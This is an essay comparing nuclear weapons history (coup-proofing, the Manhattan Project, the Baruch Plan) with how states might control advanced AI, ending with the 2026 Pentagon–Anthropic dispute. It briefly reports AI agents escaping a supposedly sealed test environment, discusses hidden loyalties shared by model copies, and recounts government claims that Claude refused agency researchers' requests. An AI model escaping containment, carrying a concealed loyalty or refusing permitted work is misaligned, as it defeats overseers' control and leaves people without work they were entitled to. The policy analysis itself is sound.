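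Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer compares Iraq and Libya in her book *Unclear Physics*. In her 2016 Good Authority article, *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons*, she writes that personalist dictators are more likely to seek the bomb but less likely to get it. In Libya, Muammar Gaddafi had dismantled so many state institutions that the programme lacked capable engineers and managers. Libya bought centrifuges from A. Q. Khan's network but never built a working enrichment plant with them, and gave up the programme in 2003.

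Iraq had better scientists and came closer to building a bomb. Saddam's regime had imprisoned the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar, but released him to lead secret enrichment work after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. In 1987 Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel took over a rival team working on centrifuges, and he later gained control of the wider programme. Saddam then had a personal loyalist in charge of competing teams. This arrangement gave the programme money and urgency, but it also led to unrealistic deadlines and made people afraid to report bad news. Iraq still had no bomb when the 1991 war and the inspections that followed ended the effort, and Kamel defected to Jordan in 1995.

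### What a distrustful ruler would do with AI

The history of nuclear programmes better fits the prediction that distrustful rulers will appoint a loyalist than the prediction that they will set up rival projects. Stalin and Saddam both feared betrayal, and both put someone close to them in charge. The German and Pakistani programmes were divided for other reasons. When rulers deliberately divided organisations, they mostly divided armed ones, such as guards and secret police. There have been so few nuclear programmes that this is only a modest reason to expect rulers to organise AI projects the same way.

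Nuclear weapons may also be a poor guide to AI, because they are almost useless in a coup. McMahon and Slantchev assume that a general can use the same resources against a foreign enemy and against the ruler, but they concede that submarines and fighter jets don't fit this assumption well. Advanced AI would fit it much better, because it would be useful at home as well as abroad. As AI takes over more of the work of soldiers and police, a ruler is therefore likely to start dividing control over it, as he does with his guards.

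A ruler who distrusts his subordinates might not need to divide AI research between them. A second nuclear laboratory needs its own uranium and equipment, but a government can train one AI model and give copies to several agencies. The ruler could put a loyalist in charge of training and have other bodies control the chips, guard the model's weights and monitor its use. Stalin did something similar when he left Beria in charge of the bomb project but gave state security to Beria's rival. Dividing control this way seems the most likely arrangement for a ruler who wants the advantages of a single project but fears the person running it.

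Giving each agency its own copy of the model protects a ruler less than rival armies do, because every copy might share any hidden loyalty in the original. De Bruin's explanation of why counterbalancing works also depends on guards expecting to lose their jobs after a coup, which doesn't apply to AI systems. The ruler would still need human rivals with the skill to inspect the model and a personal reason to stop the loyalist.

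An AI project would be easier to supervise than a nuclear programme in one respect, because a ruler can have outsiders test the model every few weeks. Saddam could not easily tell whether his enrichment teams were close to success. Regular testing makes it less risky for a ruler to appoint an able manager whose progress he can't judge himself. But tests of ability would not show whom the system would obey in a crisis.

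The nuclear figures provide little evidence about whether a government would merge private AI companies. They describe states that decided to build weapons they did not have, usually with scientists employed by the state who could not easily leave. The American government already has several capable companies competing for its contracts, so a president who feared giving anyone too much power could keep buying from more than one of them. Merging them would create the powerful organisation he feared, and many of the best researchers might resign.

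Nearly all the research on coup-proofing concerns dictatorships. An American president has much less reason to fear that his generals will overthrow him, so he is more likely to worry about leaks, resignations and officials who quietly resist his orders. Those worries would give him a reason to appoint loyalists, but little reason to build a rival AI project. China's leader has more in common with the rulers in these studies, though he too would start with several capable private companies. He could use them to limit one another's power if he were willing to give up some of the speed that pooling their chips might bring.

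## The American atomic project and the dispute over its control, 1939 to 1946

The Manhattan Project is the best-documented case of a democracy developing a decisive weapon in a single state programme. It depended on scientists who were wary of the army that ran it, and many of them lost their original reason for taking part before they finished the work. Their protests did little to change how the government used the bomb, but a year later the scientists helped end the army's control of bomb production.

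### From a letter to an army project

Private citizens prompted the project. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist, drafted a letter to President Roosevelt that Albert Einstein signed on 2 August 1939. It warned that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs and that Germany might already be working on them. Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew Roosevelt, delivered it on 11 October. Eight days later, Roosevelt replied that he had convened a board of the head of the Bureau of Standards and representatives of the army and navy (Roosevelt, 1939, *President Roosevelt’s response to Dr. Einstein*). He gave the board $6,000 for research, which the Carnegie Endowment (2005) calls a cautious first step.

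In April 1940 Einstein backed Sachs's suggestion that a nonprofit organisation with its own trustees raise money for the research, subject to the government committee's approval, but nothing came of it. That June, Roosevelt moved the uranium work to a new committee of civilian scientists under Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran a private research institution. The work still advanced slowly, because few of the scientists expected a bomb in time for the war.

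British findings changed their minds. In 1940 two refugee physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, worked out that a bomb would need kilograms rather than tons of a rare form of uranium. Information from Britain was already making a weapon look more likely that year (Library of Congress, 2020). In July 1941 a British government committee concluded that about 11 kilograms would be enough and that a bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. Bush reported this to Roosevelt in October, and Roosevelt told him to find out whether the United States could build a bomb and what it would cost.

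Bush wanted the army to build the plants because it was used to huge construction contracts and had a budget large enough to hide them in. Roosevelt agreed in June 1942. The army named its new organisation the Manhattan Engineer District in August, and in September it gave command to Leslie Groves, an engineer officer who had overseen construction of the Pentagon. Within days Groves had obtained the highest wartime priority for supplies, much like the rating that the U.S.-China Commission wanted for AI in 2024.

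The Army controlled the project, but DuPont, Union Carbide and other companies built and ran the plants under contract, and the University of California ran Los Alamos, the laboratory where scientists designed the bomb. DuPont took a fee of one dollar, partly to avoid looking like a war profiteer. This use of contractors resembles the joint venture that Aschenbrenner imagines for AI, except that in 1942 there was no atomic industry to merge.

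### Why wary scientists joined

Fear of a German bomb was the strongest motive. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, wanted a bomb only to deter Hitler from using one. The fear turned out to be mistaken. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), Hitler decided against an all-out effort in June 1942, the same month Roosevelt assigned construction to the American army. The Americans had no good evidence of Hitler's decision for more than two years.

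Trust in Roosevelt probably helped too, though it is hard to measure. In June 1943, after friction between Groves and some of the scientists, Roosevelt wrote to J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, to thank his staff and explain the need for strict secrecy. Szilard, who intensely disliked military control, kept trying to reach the president personally. In March 1945 he got Einstein to sign another letter, asking Roosevelt to meet with Szilard, but Roosevelt died in April without reading it.

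The scientists trusted the army much less, and they used their distrust to bargain over how the laboratory would be run. Groves and Oppenheimer at first planned to make Los Alamos a military laboratory, with the scientists commissioned as officers. Oppenheimer was willing, but Robert Bacher and Isidor Rabi, two physicists he badly wanted to recruit, argued that scientists could not work properly under military orders. Groves gave way and agreed that the laboratory would stay civilian during the experimental stage and become military later. Bacher accepted a job on condition that his letter of acceptance would count as his resignation on the day the laboratory became military, which it never did.

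Groves distrusted some of the scientists just as much. In October 1942 he drafted a letter for Secretary of War Henry Stimson to sign, asking the attorney general to intern Szilard as an enemy alien for the rest of the war. Stimson refused. Groves had Szilard followed instead, and Szilard went on working for the project.

Recruits who were uneasy about the government could still trust people they knew. Many joined because Oppenheimer or a former teacher asked them to, sometimes before they could learn what the work was. Such personal trust may make a project possible even when its official leaders inspire little confidence. In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) examines the scientists' reasons for working on the bomb, as recorded in Richard Rhodes's history, and finds them eerily similar to those AI developers give today. He concludes that someone will very probably build superintelligence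 if it is feasible.

### What Congress knew

The project had cost about $2 billion by the end of 1945, and for most of the war almost nobody in Congress knew what the money was for. The army hid the spending under vague headings in its budget. In February 1944 Stimson, Bush and the army's chief of staff, George Marshall, told three leaders of the House of Representatives about the bomb, and in June they told four senators. The leaders then got the funding approved without explaining it to their colleagues.

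In 1943 a Senate committee on wartime waste, chaired by Harry Truman, started asking about unexplained plants in Tennessee and Washington state. Stimson asked Truman to stop, and he did. Aschenbrenner's remark that even the vice president was in the dark fits Truman, who became vice president in January 1945, but not his predecessor, Henry Wallace, whom Roosevelt had included in the group of six that set atomic policy in 1941. Truman got his first full briefing on 25 April 1945, 13 days after he became president.

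Congress therefore could not restrain the project, but fear of its later anger still influenced the people in charge. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran the wartime economy for Roosevelt, warned the president that a relentless investigation would follow if the project failed. Oversight that comes only at the end gives officials much more reason to produce something impressive than to ask whether they should continue.

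Despite the project's secrecy, Soviet intelligence officers probably knew more about Los Alamos than most of the members of Congress who had funded it. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team, passed information to the Soviet Union, as Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, their study of early efforts to control atomic energy.

### Rotblat, the Franck Report and Szilard's petition

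In late 1944 an American intelligence team in Strasbourg found German papers showing that Germany was far from building an atomic bomb. Scientists who had joined the American project to deter Hitler no longer had that reason to continue.

*Rotblat Account*, an extract from Rotblat's 1985 memoir, describes a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was recalling this 40 years later, but it fits what Groves told a government hearing in 1954, that he had regarded Russia as the enemy almost from the time he took over the project. When Rotblat asked to leave, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a thick file accusing him of being a Soviet spy. Rotblat could easily disprove most of it, and the chief conceded that it was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was going. He sailed for Britain on Christmas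 Eve, and the official story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once the German effort had failed. Other scientists told Rotblat that they wanted to see whether the theory worked, or that the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan. Some thought the project should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most were content to let other people decide what to do with their work. He kept quiet about his reasons for leaving, so his colleagues did not know there was an example to follow.

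Scientists in Chicago had finished most of their part of the work and had more time to think about the consequences. On 11 June 1945, a committee under the physicist James Franck, with Szilard among its members, completed a report that proposed demonstrating the bomb on a desert or a barren island before representatives of other countries. The committee's main argument was that if the United States secretly built such a weapon and dropped it without warning, other countries would hardly trust a later American proposal to ban such weapons.

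The report came too late to have much chance of changing the plan. Ten days earlier, a committee advising Stimson had recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible, without warning, on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes. Franck took the report to Washington, but Stimson may never have read it. On 16 June, a panel of four senior scientists (Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton) advised that they could think of no technical demonstration likely to end the war, but added that they had no special competence in political or military questions.

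Szilard next wrote a petition to Truman. The final version, dated 17 July, the day after the first successful test, had 70 signatures. It asked the president not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused. Szilard sent it through official channels, which meant through Groves. It reached Stimson's office on 1 August, a week after the order to bomb Japan had gone out. Truman was still abroad and probably never saw it.

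The petition failed for other reasons besides Groves's delay. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer discouraged people from circulating it, and the scientists disagreed among themselves. In a July poll of 150 scientists in Chicago, 15% wanted to use the bomb in whatever way the military thought most effective, and only 2% wanted to keep it out of the war altogether. The largest group, 46%, wanted a military demonstration in Japan before full use, an option that could be read in several ways. Truman might well have used the bomb even if he had read everything the protesters wrote.

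The order of 25 July 1945 let the air force drop further atomic bombs as they became ready. No one changed this until 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, when Truman stopped the atomic bombing and required his own approval for any more. This put civilian authority over the generals but left the decision to one person. The later American rule that the president alone decides on nuclear use grew partly out of Truman's order.

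### The fight over control at home

Once the war was over and the bomb was public, scientists could argue openly. The War Department's peacetime plan, the May-Johnson bill, came before Congress in October 1945. It would have created a part-time, nine-member commission and a powerful full-time administrator, and active-duty officers could have held any of these posts. The president would have had little power to dismiss the commissioners. The bill also threatened scientists with long prison sentences for breaches of secrecy. The House Military Affairs Committee planned to finish its hearings in one day.

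Zaidi and Dafoe note that Bush, Oppenheimer and the chemist James Conant supported the bill, while most rank-and-file scientists opposed it. Herbert Anderson, who had worked with Fermi on the first reactor, wrote to a colleague that his confidence in the project's senior scientists was shaken, because they had asked the others for faith and then backed a bill he thought they could not have read properly. The younger scientists, who had trusted Oppenheimer through the war, now formed their own associations, rented offices in Washington, and lobbied senators and journalists.

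The lobbying was not always scrupulous. On 12 August 1945 the army published the Smyth Report, a general account of how the project worked. Groves wanted it partly to show scientists what they could safely say in public. The report helped the Soviet programme, which printed 30,000 copies in Russian. Szilard and others who usually opposed secrecy then complained that the army had given too much away, to make military management look careless.

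Truman turned against the bill during the autumn, after advisers told him that it would weaken both presidential and civilian control. In December, Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill with an all-civilian commission. McMahon's bill nearly lost this feature in early 1946, when news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada frightened the Senate. Senator Arthur Vandenberg proposed giving a military board broad powers to review the commission's actions. Tens of thousands of people wrote to protest, and Vandenberg settled for a weaker version.

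The McMahon Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, gave control of atomic energy to a commission of five full-time civilians. The president appointed them with the Senate's consent and could remove them. A joint committee of Congress had the right to be kept fully informed, a large change from wartime practice. On 1 January 1947 the new Atomic Energy Commission took over the project's plants, laboratories and bombs from the army.

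The Act also created one of the strictest state monopolies in American history. The government owned all the material that could fuel a bomb and nearly all the plants that could make it. Nobody could patent an atomic weapon. Information about bombs was secret as soon as anyone thought of it, even someone who had never worked for the government, and passing it on with intent to harm the United States could be punished by death. The Act also ended cooperation with Britain, which Roosevelt had promised Churchill would continue after the war. The scientists got the civilian control they had campaigned for, but the Act kept much of the secrecy they had opposed.

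The armed forces kept a good deal of influence. The Act required a military officer to head the commission's weapons division. A committee of officers advised the commission and could take disagreements to the heads of the armed services, who could appeal to the president. The services also said how many bombs they needed, and bombs were the commission's main business for most of its early years.

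The commission kept physical custody of the weapons at first. In 1948 the military asked for them, and Truman refused, saying that this was not an ordinary military weapon. But he began to transfer some during the Korean War, and by the end of the 1950s the armed forces held most of the stockpile, though civilian control formally lasted much longer. Civilian control also did not protect the scientists from suspicion. In 1954 the civilian commission, not the army, revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance.

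### A plan that would rely less on trust

Some of the people who built the bomb wanted an international authority to control it. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the project before an arms race began. Bohr thought he had persuaded Roosevelt to take the idea seriously, but according to Zaidi and Dafoe, the meeting mainly left Roosevelt thinking that Bohr might be a security risk. That September, Bush and Conant told Stimson that other countries could catch up within four years, and they recommended sharing scientific information and setting up international inspections.

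In January 1946 Byrnes, by then secretary of state, set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson. The committee asked a group of consultants led by David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, to work out a plan. Oppenheimer was the only physicist in the group and had the most influence on the plan. They finished it in March.

The consultants thought inspection alone would fail. If countries could run their own uranium mines and plants, an inspector would have to work out whether each one was for electricity or bombs, and a government could change its mind after the inspector left. They instead proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium and carry out all the dangerous work. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* makes control of these raw materials the authority's first purpose. Under this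 plan, an unauthorised mine or enrichment plant would be a violation whatever its owner said it was for, so inspectors would have to find it but would not have to judge the owner's intentions.

The authority would also do its own research. The consultants expected this to attract better scientists than a police force could, and to keep the authority from falling behind the people it was watching. It would license less dangerous activities, such as ordinary power stations, which would run on uranium the authority had "denatured" so that it couldn't be used in bombs. Denaturing uranium in this way is not technically possible, though the consultants believed it was. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that if one country seized those on its territory, the others would have a warning and plants of their own.

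The plan would reduce the need to trust governments' intentions later, but it required more trust while countries were setting it up. The United States would hand over its bombs only at the end, and the plan gave no date for it to stop making them. The United States, for its part, would have to share knowledge that could help a rival. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* acknowledged that the plan would probably speed up the loss of the American monopoly, though it considered that loss inevitable. According to a history from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the whole plan depended on American and Soviet cooperation.

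### Baruch's changes and the Soviet answer

Truman appointed Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom conservatives in Congress respected, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch said he would not be a "messenger boy" for other people's proposals, and he altered this one considerably. In his version, private companies could mine and refine uranium. Violators would face swift and certain punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and the great powers could not use their Security Council vetoes to block the punishment. The plan would begin with a survey of raw materials, including those in the Soviet Union.

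The survey favoured the United States, because the Soviet Union would have to reveal its uranium supplies before the Americans gave up anything comparable, and the Americans could then, in effect, withdraw. Henry Wallace, then secretary of commerce, compared the arrangement to a card game in which the Soviets had two cards, their uranium supplies and the progress of their science, and had to show both before the Americans decided whether to play.

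Five days after Baruch's speech in June 1946, Andrei Gromyko presented a Soviet plan that put disarmament before inspections. All countries would agree to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would stay. Since only the United States had any bombs, it would have to disarm before finding out whether the inspections worked. Neither side could accept the other's order of steps.

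The Soviet objections were partly reasonable. *Pravda* asked why the Americans could go on making bombs during most of the transition to international control. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any international authority to be American in practice, since the United States and its allies dominated the United Nations. Inspections could also reveal the location of Soviet plants to an enemy that might bomb them. This fear had some basis, since several American generals and writers favoured a preventive attack while the United States was the only country with the bomb. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum threatening to bomb Soviet atomic plants unless the Soviet Union accepted the Baruch Plan.

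In December 1946 the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not take effect without Soviet agreement, and the Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb in August 1949.

### Why the plan failed

Critics of Baruch blame his terms for the failure of the negotiations. They argue that he insisted on removing the veto over punishments even though the veto had little practical value, since a country facing punishment for breaking the treaty would probably fight whether or not it had one. He then stressed the point so much that he could hardly back down. Some historians think his plan was propaganda from the start, but *The Baruch Plan*, a House Foreign Affairs Committee study from the 1970s, treats it as a serious attempt at international control.

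Baruch's terms can't fully explain the failure to reach an agreement, because Stalin would probably have refused milder ones. He had committed himself to a Soviet bomb after Hiroshima and did not want foreign inspectors in his country. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up building one. Most of the evidence on the Soviet side is thin, but none of it suggests that Stalin was waiting for better terms.

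American leaders felt little urgency to reach an agreement. Many expected to keep the atomic monopoly for years and to stay ahead afterwards. Groves thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and the industry to process it. Bush and Conant estimated that the monopoly would last four years, which was almost exactly right. If American leaders had believed them, they would have had more reason to make concessions for an agreement. Instead, they thought failure would do them little harm, and they did not want to reveal how few bombs they had (still fewer than 20 in 1947).

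The plan might also have failed under almost any pair of leaders, because inspectors would have had to go nearly everywhere in the Soviet Union to reassure the Americans, and their inspections would have revealed possible targets for an American attack. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any arrangement could have given one side enough information without seeming to threaten the other's survival. They conclude that the plan failed for several reasons, each sufficient on its own, and that clearer policymaking would not have saved it. They think only very different circumstances might have, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or a rough balance of military power.

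This account seems the most convincing, though a single case can't show how much each cause mattered. It implies that good design was not enough. The consultants found an ingenious way to avoid relying on promises in the long run, but neither government would accept being weaker than the other during the few years of transition.

The domestic dispute also hindered the push for international control. Distrust of generals at home led many scientists to both causes, which then competed for the same few people's attention. Scientists spent much of 1946 lobbying for a civilian commission, which left them less time to examine the international plan. Republicans who sided with the army on domestic control tended to side with it on international control too.

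### When distrust had an effect

The scientists' distrust mattered most when someone needed their consent. In early 1943 Groves could not build a laboratory without physicists like Bacher, so he dropped the plan to put them in uniform. In late 1945 Congress needed experts to explain a weapon it barely understood, and voters could take part in the debate. Between those dates the project was already staffed and still secret, and almost nothing that Rotblat, Franck or Szilard did made a difference.

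This case gives stronger support to the view that a government AI project would happen despite distrust than to the view that distrust would prevent it. The army got the bomb built on its own terms, and the government used it as planned. Even the opponents of military control wanted the state to keep its monopoly. Almost all of them were arguing about who should run the project, at a time when fear of a rival made abandoning it seem irresponsible. The evidence for the other view is that the army had to bargain and lost formal control within 18 months of the war's end.

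### The limits of the analogy

AI researchers have more choices than physicists had in 1943. Someone who left Los Alamos could not build atomic bombs for a competitor, but someone who leaves one AI company can usually join another. If several companies still existed when a government started its project, researchers' refusals to work on it could hurt the project more than refusals hurt Groves's. But researchers' advantage will shrink as AI does more of the research.

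Zaidi and Dafoe list other differences between nuclear weapons and AI. Chips and software are harder to track than uranium. A country that can reliably retaliate with nuclear weapons gains little from adding more, but there is no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful. The diplomats of 1946 also had photographs of the destruction in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. No comparable AI disaster has happened, and it would be reckless to wait for one.

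The historian Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, objects to comparing AI to the nuclear arms race because the comparison is secretly comforting. People who make it know that the arms race did not end in nuclear war, and they may assume that the AI race will turn out all right too.

Rebecca Gibbons, who studies nuclear politics, makes a more specific criticism in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026), though she accepts that the comparison is a useful warning about giving one person enormous responsibility. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can release a model that might eventually harm millions. Like Aschenbrenner, she sees more restraints on a president, who can be impeached or removed under the 25th Amendment, than on a company's chief executive. She concludes that oversight and regulation should apply to everyone who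 develops AI.

She admits there are legitimate questions about how restraints on a president work in practice, and the history of the bomb justifies her caution. For most of the war, Congress did not know about the project, so it could not have impeached anyone over it.

Gibbons also compares how each technology is kept under control. Nuclear states guard their weapons closely and try to make unauthorised use impossible, a standard the Pentagon calls "surety". AI companies make their money by distributing their models as widely and quickly as they can. A government project could remove that commercial pressure by keeping its best models to itself. But in Gibbons's main example, the July 2026 attack on the company Hugging Face, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly sealed environment before any customer was involved. Groves could lock a bomb in a vault and expect it to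 stay there, but a general in charge of an AI project would need much better ways of containing its models than OpenAI had.

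## What the United States and China have done so far

By December 2026, neither the United States nor China had announced a unified, government-led project for advanced AI. Both governments had become more involved with their AI companies through contracts, public money, informal pressure and, in China, licensing, but they still let the companies compete. The American evidence is more useful for understanding trust, because one company sued the government and both sides had to explain what they feared.

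### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order compared the mission's urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's, and Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Signs Order Launching 'Project Genesis' to Accelerate AI Science and Research* (2025) presented it as an effort on that scale. The Energy Department, which inherited Los Alamos and other laboratories from the Manhattan Project, runs the mission.

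The Genesis Mission's goals do not include building AGI, though. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) describes a "closed-loop" platform that combines the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data so that AI can help plan experiments and learn from the results. According to CIO Dive, the order's goals include faster discovery, a more productive workforce, energy dominance and a better return on public research spending.

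The order does not restrict what private companies can train, and the companies take part in the mission. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On the scale of state control, the government is a partner and customer with its own facilities. Those facilities could not support a frontier project alone. The department's most powerful supercomputer at the time, El Capitan, had roughly 44,000 processors suited to AI, while a single xAI site in Memphis had about 200,000.

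### The ultimatum to Anthropic

Anthropic signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains that the company wanted to keep excluding two uses of Claude, fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, while the department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. In late February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, a few days to accept the department's wording. Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic under the Defense Production Act if Amodei refused, or to declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label previously associated with suppliers under the influence of hostile states.

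Amodei refused and pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential. On 27 February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave some of them six months to do so. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation the same day, and within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks.

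Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said that current models were not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person. He also argued that the government can already buy much of the data that Americans leave behind, and that AI could assemble it into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He thought the law had not caught up, so a promise to use Claude only lawfully did little to reassure Anthropic.

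The Pentagon feared that a supplier could fail or overrule it during a war. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government told the court that Claude had declined to help researchers at one agency with their questions, and that Anthropic had objected that a possible military operation would breach its terms of use. Officials argued that people could die if the model refused requests during an operation. Anthropic had since resolved the refusals, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), but an officer might still reasonably worry about future ones.

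Each side had less leverage than it seemed to. The threat to cancel the contract was weak because the contract was small for a company that put its annualised revenue at about $14 billion that February. The designation was much more dangerous to Anthropic, because it could also force military contractors to stop using Claude in their work for the department. Anthropic had leverage because Claude was already in use on classified systems and the government needed months to replace it. But Hegseth could turn to a competitor that was willing to take Anthropic's place, whereas Groves had to bargain with Bacher over military control of Los Alamos because few other physicists had Bacher's ability.

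### What the Defense Production Act permits

The Defense Production Act lets the president make companies accept defence contracts and put them ahead of other work. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities, but he can control the general civilian market for a material only if he finds that it is scarce and essential to national defence. Other parts of the Act cover loans, purchases and information. President Biden used the Act in 2023 to make companies report their largest training runs, but Trump revoked his order in January 2025. Most of the Act expires unless Congress periodically renews it.

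An order for Claude without the two exclusions would probably have been the easiest for the government to defend. Anthropic already sold Claude to the Pentagon, so officials could have said they were changing only the terms. But the Commerce Department's rules let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something the supplier does not supply. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was a regular term, and that a version of Claude retrained to stop refusing was a new product. A president might reply that the Act contains no such exceptions. No court has settled the question for AI, because the Pentagon never carried out the threat.

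Compelling Anthropic to hand over the model itself would be harder. The company sells access to Claude, not copies of its weights, and the government would probably owe it compensation for taking them. The maximum criminal penalty for wilfully disobeying an order under the Act is a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The fine would do little to deter a large AI company, but the prison term might deter its executives.

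The Defense Production Act gives the president no power to merge companies. It also excludes contracts of employment, so he could not use it to force researchers to work for a government project. He might get close to a merger by allocating chips and data centres to one project, as Hastings-Woodhouse describes, but this would rely on a disputed reading of the law. The Act is more useful if companies agree to cooperate, because it lets them make voluntary agreements for national defence and gives them a defence against antitrust suits. Companies might well agree out of fear, which is presumably why Aschenbrenner put "voluntarily" in quotation marks.

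### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because Hegseth had based it on two laws. On 27 August, a federal judge in California ruled for the company and permanently blocked the designation under one of them, a military procurement statute. That statute concerns the risk that an adversary will compromise a sensitive system, and the judge found no such risk. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the court also held that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy.

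The appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers manipulation by "any person", not just an adversary. The majority thought that Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic had no access to the model after delivery. It also found that the Pentagon had skipped steps the law requires before an exclusion, but considered the error harmless. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought that this law, too, required malicious intent.

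The two courts considered the same facts but disagreed about the government's motive. The California judge saw punishment for speech, while the majority in Washington saw an ordinary response to a company that would not accept a contract term. Which court was right matters a great deal for trust in the government, because a department that punishes a company for criticising it would be a worrying owner of all the country's frontier AI.

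The Washington ruling allowed the Pentagon to keep Claude out of its own contracts. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* warns that the ruling may turn a tool meant for hostile suppliers into one the government can use against American companies whose restrictions conflict with what it wants. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, calls the decision troubling.

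On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the Washington court to rehear the case. Its petition argued that without a rehearing, American companies risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. A think tank aligned with Trump then backed the Pentagon, citing Anthropic's own statements about the threat that frontier models pose to the world (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*).

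On 18 November, the administration opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The request was still pending two days later, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings for the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Three cases are a small sample, but they make the September decision an uncertain guide to the law.

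Aschenbrenner counts on courts to restrain a government that controls superintelligence. Here the courts offered some protection. A judge blocked one designation and wrote that the government had broken the Constitution. But the judgment took almost six months, and the Pentagon had a second law it could use. Steptoe notes that the Washington court resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake. Judges would presumably hear that argument more often about a single project.

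### How far the dispute moved the state towards a single project

The dispute led people in the industry to discuss nationalization more openly. That weekend, while answering questions online about OpenAI's new Pentagon agreement, Sam Altman called a government AGI project unlikely, though he had long thought it might be better. Futurism reports that Alex Karp, chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, predicted more crudely that AI companies would bring nationalization on themselves if they took away white-collar jobs while refusing to help the military. Elon Musk called this a good point.

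Altman's forecast deserves limited weight because he gave no probability and runs a company that a government project would absorb. Casey Newton, a technology journalist, thought Altman did not want nationalization, at least for now, and hoped an agreement with the Pentagon might relieve the pressure. Still, Altman's remarks suggest that not every AI executive would resist a government project on principle. Kevin Roose, Newton's podcast co-host, feared that the industry was in "an early dress rehearsal" for nationalization.

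The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic differed in one respect from a single government-led project. A government gathering its best AI into one programme would want Anthropic's researchers and models, but the Pentagon cut itself off from them. It could do so because it had other suppliers. If Anthropic had been the only one, Hegseth would have had to accept its terms or try to compel it, and he might well have used the Defense Production Act.

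But the dispute also made soft nationalization easier. If the Washington ruling survives, any company that wants to sell to the military or its contractors has to consider what the Pentagon might do if the company refuses a use of its model. OpenAI said its agreement kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, while accepting the Pentagon's general right to lawful use. These limits are a meaningful protection only if OpenAI can detect violations by officials and is willing to stop them after just seeing what happened to a competitor that tried.

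Anthropic acted on its distrust and kept its two exclusions and its independence, but it did not get the result it wanted, because the Pentagon bought frontier AI elsewhere. A refusal would matter much more if several laboratories made it together. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter in February supporting Anthropic's limits, but their employers did not withdraw from military work.

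### An accord without legal force

The rest of the government's conduct in 2026 was milder. On 2 June, Trump signed an order that invited companies to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using classified tests of their hacking ability. Participation was voluntary, and the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing. However, the restrictions on Fable 5 that summer suggest that officials could get more from a company than the order formally asked for.

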